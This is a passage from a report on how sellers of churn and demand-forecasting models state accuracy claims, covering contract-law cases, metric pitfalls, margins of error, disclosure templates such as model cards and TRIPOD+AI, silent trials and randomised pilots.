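The legal effect of an accuracy figure depends on where it appears as well as on its wording. Many software contracts state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which usually stops a buyer from treating a number in a brochure or demonstration as a warranty. The buyer may still be able to argue that the provider misrepresented the product to win the sale, though that is often harder to prove.

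In English law, a business that gives a customer a forecast may be promising that it prepared the forecast with reasonable care. In the 1960s Esso told a prospective tenant, Philip Mardon, that a new petrol station would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. Esso had made the estimate for a site with its pumps facing the main road. The planning authority then insisted on putting them at the back, and Esso didn't revise the figure. The station sold about 78,000 gallons in its first 15 months. In 1976 the Court of Appeal held that Esso had not guaranteed the 200,000 gallons, but had broken a promise that it had prepared the forecast with reasonable care, because it used an estimate made for the original layout.

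A provider that quotes an old test result for a new kind of customer may be in a similar position, at least under English law. The buyer would only have to show that the provider was careless with a figure it was better placed than the buyer to check, not that it guaranteed a result.

### Arguing about the test

An accuracy figure in a contract doesn't help much if the parties haven't agreed how to measure it. Suppose the subscription company's contract promises only "94% accuracy", and a software fault stops the system flagging anyone. Accuracy rises to 95.0%, so the provider still meets the contract.

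A better metric can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the contract promises precision of at least 40%. Model A's true precision is 41.7%, but the company's records show only 29.2% because some people who would have left accept offers and stay. The company accuses the provider of breaking the contract, although the model met the promised precision.

The parties can also dispute whether a poor result is a breach or bad luck. If the provider promises 50% recall and the company checks it on 200 customers, ten of whom leave, a model that meets that standard will still find three or fewer of the ten about 17% of the time.

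The buyer normally has to prove its case, so it needs the system's original scores, the threshold and model version in use on each date, and the eventual outcomes. If the product is hosted, the provider may hold most of these records. The provider will probably argue that the buyer's data were poor or that the market had changed, as i2 Technologies blamed Nike's customisation for the failures of i2's planning system.

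A company that wins its case may still recover little money. Suppose the company proves that Model A found only 1,500 leavers on its list of 6,000 instead of the promised 2,500. The company's profit for the quarter was $30,000 instead of $90,000. But software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and limit damages to about a year's fees, so the company might recover only part of what it paid for the software.

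Limits on liability may not protect a provider that lied. In 2000 the British broadcaster Sky hired EDS, an American technology company, to build a customer-service system. In 2010 a judge found that an EDS manager had dishonestly told Sky that EDS had properly analysed how long the work would take. The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but the cap didn't apply to deceit, and EDS paid £318 million to settle the case.

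## What a useful performance claim would contain

Buyers of churn and forecasting software have no general legal right to see test results, so they have to ask for them. Ten items would cover most of the decisions the subscription company has to make.

| The provider states | The buyer can then decide |
|---|---|
| The outcome and the time window | Whether the model predicts something the company can still prevent |
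| The test population and the dates | Whether to rely on the result without a new test |
| The base rate | What precision to expect at its own base rate |
| Results per 1,000 cases at a named threshold | How many staff and offers it needs |
| The result of a simple baseline | Whether to buy a model at all |
| Calibration | Whether it can set a threshold from its costs or has to find one by trial |
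| Results for each main segment | Which customers to handle some other way |
| The share of cases the system declines | How much work stays with staff |
| Uncertainty | Whether the gap between two products is real |
| Conditions under which the figure lapses | When to test again |

Counts per 1,000 cases are easier to use than percentages such as 50% recall and 42% precision, which are shares of different groups. The counts all have the same denominator, so a manager can turn "60 flagged per 1,000" into a number of phone calls.

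### Rewriting "95% accurate"

Suppose a provider sells one model with three preset thresholds, which produce the lists that this report has called Models A, B and C. Its brochure says "95% accurate". That is true at the strictest threshold (Model C's), where the model is 95.5% accurate. The provider could instead begin with this:

> Before the quarter starts, the model flags 60 of every 1,000 subscribers as likely to leave. In our test, 25 of those 60 left and 35 stayed. Another 25 subscribers left without having been flagged. Calling the 60 subscribers who had gone longest without logging in would have reached 14 of the people who left.

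The details, also invented, would follow on the same page.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The subscriber cancels or fails to renew within the quarter. Pausing doesn't count. |
| Test | All 100,000 subscribers of one company, scored on 1 July 2026 and followed to 30 September. The model trained only on earlier quarters, and the company sent no offers during the test. |
| Base rate | 50 per 1,000 left. |
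| Baselines | Flagging nobody is 95.0% accurate and finds no leavers. The login rule finds 14 per 1,000. |
| Segments | Per 1,000 who joined within a year: 170 flagged, 60 of whom left, and 70 leavers missed. Per 1,000 others: 33 flagged, 16 of whom left, and 14 missed. |
| Not scored | Another 4,000 people who had joined in the previous 30 days. Of these, 600 left. |
| Uncertainty | Recall was 50%, give or take 1.4 points for chance. In the four quarters before, it ranged from 44% to 53%. |
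| Lapses | On 30 June 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the model, the company changes its prices, new subscribers pass 30% of the total, or the quarterly leaving rate moves outside 4% to 6%. |

Including the 600 new subscribers on the "not scored" line who left lowers the model's recall from 50% to 45%, because it identified 2,500 of the 5,600 subscribers who left.

A provider may not know what an offer costs the buyer, and so may be unable to choose the right threshold. It can instead divide customers into bands and publish results for every threshold.

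| Band, per 1,000 customers | Average predicted chance of leaving | Left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 highest scores | 64% | 10 | 67% |
| Next 45 | 35% | 15 | 33% |
| Next 80 | 24% | 20 | 25% |
| Remaining 860 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.6% |

The company keeps adding bands as long as the share who left is above its break-even probability. If an offer costs $10, the break-even is 16.7%, so the company should contact the top three bands. At $18, the break-even is 30%, so it should contact only the top two. The second and last columns also show that the scores are well calibrated. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested adding a slider to digital documents so that readers could see the results at any threshold.

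A team that can make only a fixed number of calls can choose between two models without knowing its costs. Flores and colleagues show that ranking models by precision among a fixed number of top-scored cases gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit.

### Rewriting a demand forecast

Now suppose a provider tells a clothing chain that its forecasts are "90% accurate", which is true of the chain's total coat sales each month. The shops order by style, three weeks ahead, so they need something more like this:

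> Our forecast of weekly sales for one coat style in one shop, made three weeks ahead, is wrong by 4 coats on average, where average sales are 10. A simple rule that repeats the latest known week's sales is wrong by 5. If a missed sale costs $5 and a leftover coat costs $1, ordering from our forecast costs $7.70 per style per week, compared with $9.40 for the simple rule.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
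| Test | 1,000 combinations of shop and style over 12 weeks, from 7 September to 29 November 2026. We did not update the forecasts after the order date. |
| Weeks without sales | 9%, nearly all for slow-selling styles. |
| Bias | Forecasts were 0.5 coats a week too low. |
| Ranges | Demand was within the forecast's 83rd percentile in 78% of weeks. |
| Slow sellers | For the 200 combinations that sell about one coat a week, the forecast did no better than the percentiles of past sales. |
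| Other costs | If a leftover coat also costs $5, our forecast costs $20 and the simple rule $25. |
| No forecast | 150 combinations with under eight weeks of history. We also left out the 6% of weeks in which a shop sold out. |
| Uncertainty | The average error was 3.1 coats in the best week and 6.2 in the worst, which was the first cold week. |
| Lapses | On 28 February 2027, or earlier if delivery takes more than three weeks or the chain runs a promotion unlike those in the test. |

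The line on ranges is the equivalent of a calibration figure, and it shows that the stated 83rd percentile is too low. A shop that orders that amount will run short in 22% of weeks instead of 17%, so it should order a little more. The true rate is probably higher, because the provider left out the weeks when shops sold out, and demand was probably high in those weeks.

The test contains 12,000 forecasts, but a cold week raises demand in every shop at once. For judging how accurate the forecast is in different weather, the test is closer to 12 cases, one per week, than to 12,000, so results from the best and worst weeks are more useful here than a margin of error.

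### How many test customers are enough

The uncertainty in recall depends on the number of leavers in the test. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of leavers)

If 5% of 2,000 test customers leave, the test includes 100 leavers. A model that finds 50 of them has a measured recall of 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or 9.8 percentage points, so its true recall could plausibly be from about 40% to 60%.

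| Test customers | Leavers | Plausible range for a recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 8,000 | 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 49% to 51% |

On the same 2,000 customers, an accuracy of 94% has a range of only 93% to 95%. A provider could add "plus or minus one point" to its headline figure without telling the buyer how well the model identifies customers who leave. If the company sends 6,000 offers at its usual prices, it earns $60,000 a quarter with a recall of 40% and $120,000 with a recall of 60%.

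If 1% of customers leave, even a range of 40% to 60% requires 10,000 test customers. Performance is also harder to measure precisely for segments. The 2,000 test customers would include only about 50 leavers who joined within the last year, so the margin of error for that group would be about 14 points.

Small tests also make products hard to compare. If two providers report recalls of 50% and 56% from separate tests on 2,000 customers each, the six-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. Buyers can make a better comparison by running both models on the same customers and looking at the customers who left whom only one model found, since the cases where the models agree don't show which is better.

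### Four existing templates

Mitchell and colleagues popularized structured disclosure by proposing that developers publish a "model card" of one or two pages with each model. The card covers the model's intended uses, the test data, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it, and results for different groups of people. Their sample card, for software that detects smiles in photographs, gives four error rates with 95% intervals at a threshold of 0.5. It shows that when the software classifies a face as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Their list of what a card should contain omits the base rate, calibration and any baseline for comparison.

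*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough of the four. It lists 27 items for medical researchers to report when they develop or test a prediction model, including the outcome and its time horizon, the dates of the data, the number of patients with and without the outcome, calibration, and confidence intervals. Researchers who rebalanced their data have to say how they did it and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Researchers also have to report what treatments patients received, because treatment can change the outcome, just as retention offers can in a churn test.

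ISO/IEC TS 4213 is an international specification for testing classification models. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) reproduces it unchanged. The specification advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and suggests checking results against a rule that always predicts the majority class. Testers should report the type of processor, the size and composition of the test data, and the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions at "representative operating points" (thresholds). The specification doesn't include calibration or the dates of the data among the things to report. It also doesn't cover forecasts of quantities, but a draft replacement from May 2026, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, does.

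In Britain, NHSX's *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (2020) has ten questions for hospitals, and NHS AI Lab's *AI buyer's guide assessment template* (2022) turns them into a form to complete about a product. Staff have to record the threshold and whether it suits their use, how the product compares with current practice, and how much decline in performance they will accept. The form omits confidence intervals and calibration. The guide's chapter on performance, *Does this product perform in line with the manufacturer's claims*, tells buyers to pay attention to the threshold, but then recommends AUC as a helpful measure because the other metrics are complex. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a buyer who relied on it wouldn't learn how the product performs at the threshold they would use.

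This table sets the ten items against what each template requires. Some of the "partly" entries are matters of judgment.

| Item | Model cards | TRIPOD+AI | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | NHS template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time window | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Test population and dates | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Base rate | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Results at a named threshold | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
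| Baseline | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Calibration | No | Yes | No | No |
| Segments | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Cases declined | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Conditions for lapsing | Partly | No | No | Partly |

A business could start from TRIPOD+AI, replace the medical terms, and add a baseline, the share of cases declined and an expiry date for the performance figure. None of the templates includes an expiry date, though the NHS form comes close with its question about acceptable drift.

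### Whether templates change what people report

Developers often leave evaluation results out of the documentation they publish with their models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these documents, called model cards, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In October 2022, 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. The team's text analysis could identify results in only about a quarter of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all the cards. Evaluation sections were more common among the most popular models, appearing in 47 of the top 100 cards.

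The researchers also wrote new model cards for 42 popular models whose cards were missing or very short. Each took about 40 minutes to write. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models whose cards the researchers didn't change. So better documentation can take little time and may attract users, although download counts don't measure whether those users chose a suitable model.

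Commercial products have had similar gaps. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021) describes a study of 12 prediction models that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals. The researchers compared the models' documentation with 220 recommendations from 15 published guidelines, and the models met barely 40% of them. Only a third of the models had been tested outside the setting that supplied their training data, and almost none came with an analysis of net benefit.

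These studies show what people leave out, but not whether a template made any difference. Singh (2025), *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 214 abstracts of orthopaedic AI studies from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI appeared with 308 from the 18 months after. The share giving confidence intervals fell from 18.7% to 16.6%, and with samples of this size, a real improvement of more than about five points is unlikely. The share giving both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, which could be chance or a real gain of as much as 15 points. One person did all the scoring, and many of the later papers were probably finished before the guideline came out, so it is too early to call TRIPOD+AI a failure.

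The older version of the TRIPOD checklist has been available for longer, but *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* found that only six of 140 studies cited it and that the typical study followed 57% of it. One journal advised contributors to consult the checklist but did not require it, and its papers cited TRIPOD no more often than another journal's. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* also reports low adherence, with machine-learning models doing worse than conventional ones, though it judged the two groups by different versions of the checklist.

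Singh cites earlier research in which journals improved reporting by making authors submit a completed checklist. A business could similarly refuse to consider a bid until the provider has filled in every item. A form alone isn't enough, since more than half of the providers that completed the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets gave no performance results.

### Keeping the claim short and honest

A ten-item claim doesn't help if the person signing the contract doesn't read it. Schwartz and Waters cite research on communication between experts and lay people in which technical detail without context made decisions harder, and they argue that leaders need a simple "gist" of value and risk. The quoted paragraphs above are meant to provide that gist. Collins and colleagues similarly provide a separate 13-item list for a study's abstract.

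The summary could easily become another misleading claim if the provider can choose what goes into it. A buyer can prevent this by specifying the contents in advance. For a yes/no prediction, the summary needs four counts per 1,000 cases, all at the threshold the buyer will use: cases flagged, correct flags, real cases missed, and real cases the baseline finds.

Providers can also mislead with a claim that is complete and truthful. Suppose a provider tests a model with a true recall of 50% on ten clients, each with 100 leavers. By chance, the best of the ten results will typically be about 58%. If the provider publishes only that test, every item on the form can be correct. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the value of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and suggest outside audits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests of language models,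 warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high score for complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous test.

The cheapest outside test is one the buyer runs. The buyer gives each provider a copy of its own customer records as they stood on a past date, but withholds the list of customers who later left. The providers return scores, which the buyer compares with the list. This prevents a provider from choosing a favourable test or tuning its model to the answers. The test takes some staff time and requires a data-protection agreement, and the buyer must make sure the records contain nothing added after that date.

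### Silent trials

Tests on old records can still miss problems that appear in live use. The University of Michigan checked Epic's model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 30,000 of its patients. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers estimated that the model missed about two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Epic disputes the findings.

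In a silent trial, the system runs on live data and stores its predictions, but nobody acts on them. The company then compares the predictions with what happened. A silent trial can show that a data field arrives too late, and offers don't distort its results. The subscription company could measure recall to within about 1.4 percentage points in one quarter. A company with 2,000 subscribers would need four quarters to get within five points.

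Hospitals are the main users of silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 examples published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines, and researchers described and justified the trials in widely different ways. A business will therefore have to set its own rules, and it should write down before the trial starts what result would make it buy.

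The main cost of a silent trial is the delay, which loses the company $90,000 in profit over a quarter if Model A works as promised. If the model is no better than choosing customers at random, the trial saves the company from losing $42,000 on offers. Ignoring the licence fee and later quarters, a full silent trial is worthwhile only if the company is at least about 68% sure that the model is useless. This calculation changes when acting on a wrong prediction does serious harm, as in medicine or lending. A silent trial also can't show whether offers persuade anybody to stay.

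### Randomised pilots

A randomised pilot can answer that question. The company sends offers to a random half of the 6,000 people Model A flags and none to the other half. If 30% of would-be leavers accept, 29.2% of the first group will leave, compared with 41.7% of the second. The difference is 12.5 points, give or take 2.4, so the company can be confident its campaign works. Withholding the other 3,000 offers costs about $45,000 in profit.

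This pilot tests the offer on the model's list, but it doesn't show whether that list is better than the one the company's old method would have produced. To find out, the company has to divide all its customers at random into two halves, and use the model for one and the login rule for the other. About 4.25% of customers in the model's half should leave, compared with about 4.6% in the other half. With 50,000 customers in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.26 points, which is only just small enough to detect the expected difference of 0.35 points. A chain can test a demand forecast similarly by randomly choosing which shops use it to place orders, though it will need many shops because sales vary so much between them.

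Pilots can also do harm, as the South American operator's calls did, so a company trying a new kind of offer should start with a small group. The result applies only to the offer, prices and staff in the pilot. A team that gives 3,000 customers careful attention may be less persuasive when it has to call 14,000.

### Paying by results

A company can also make the provider share the risk by linking the provider's fee to results. A fee based on accuracy would have the same flaw as the contract described earlier that promised only "94% accuracy", and a fee for each leaver flagged would reward the provider for flagging everybody. A fee for each additional customer kept, compared with a random group that gets no offer, would match the company's interests most closely.

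Suppose the fee is $40 per customer kept, and the company withholds offers from 600 of the 6,000 flagged customers. The other 5,400 offers should keep about 675 people, for a fee of $27,000. But the estimate depends on how many of the 600 leave, so chance alone could put the fee between about $18,000 and $36,000. With a larger comparison group, the fee is more predictable but the company loses more sales. The two sides could also average the fee over several quarters.

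Providers have reasons to resist being paid by results. Their income would depend on the quality of the buyer's offers and on whether the buyer's staff make the calls, and the buyer would hold the records used to calculate the fee. Many would charge more to cover the risk. A provider paid only for customers kept during the quarter would also have no financial reason to help keep them afterwards, so the contract needs a longer measurement period, which delays payment.

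None of this works well for a small company. With 2,000 subscribers split into two groups, the margin of error on the leaving rate is about 1.8 points, more than twice the effect Model A would have. A small company would probably do better to look for a provider that has run pilots with several similar businesses and can show the combined results, and to sign a contract it can leave after a quarter.
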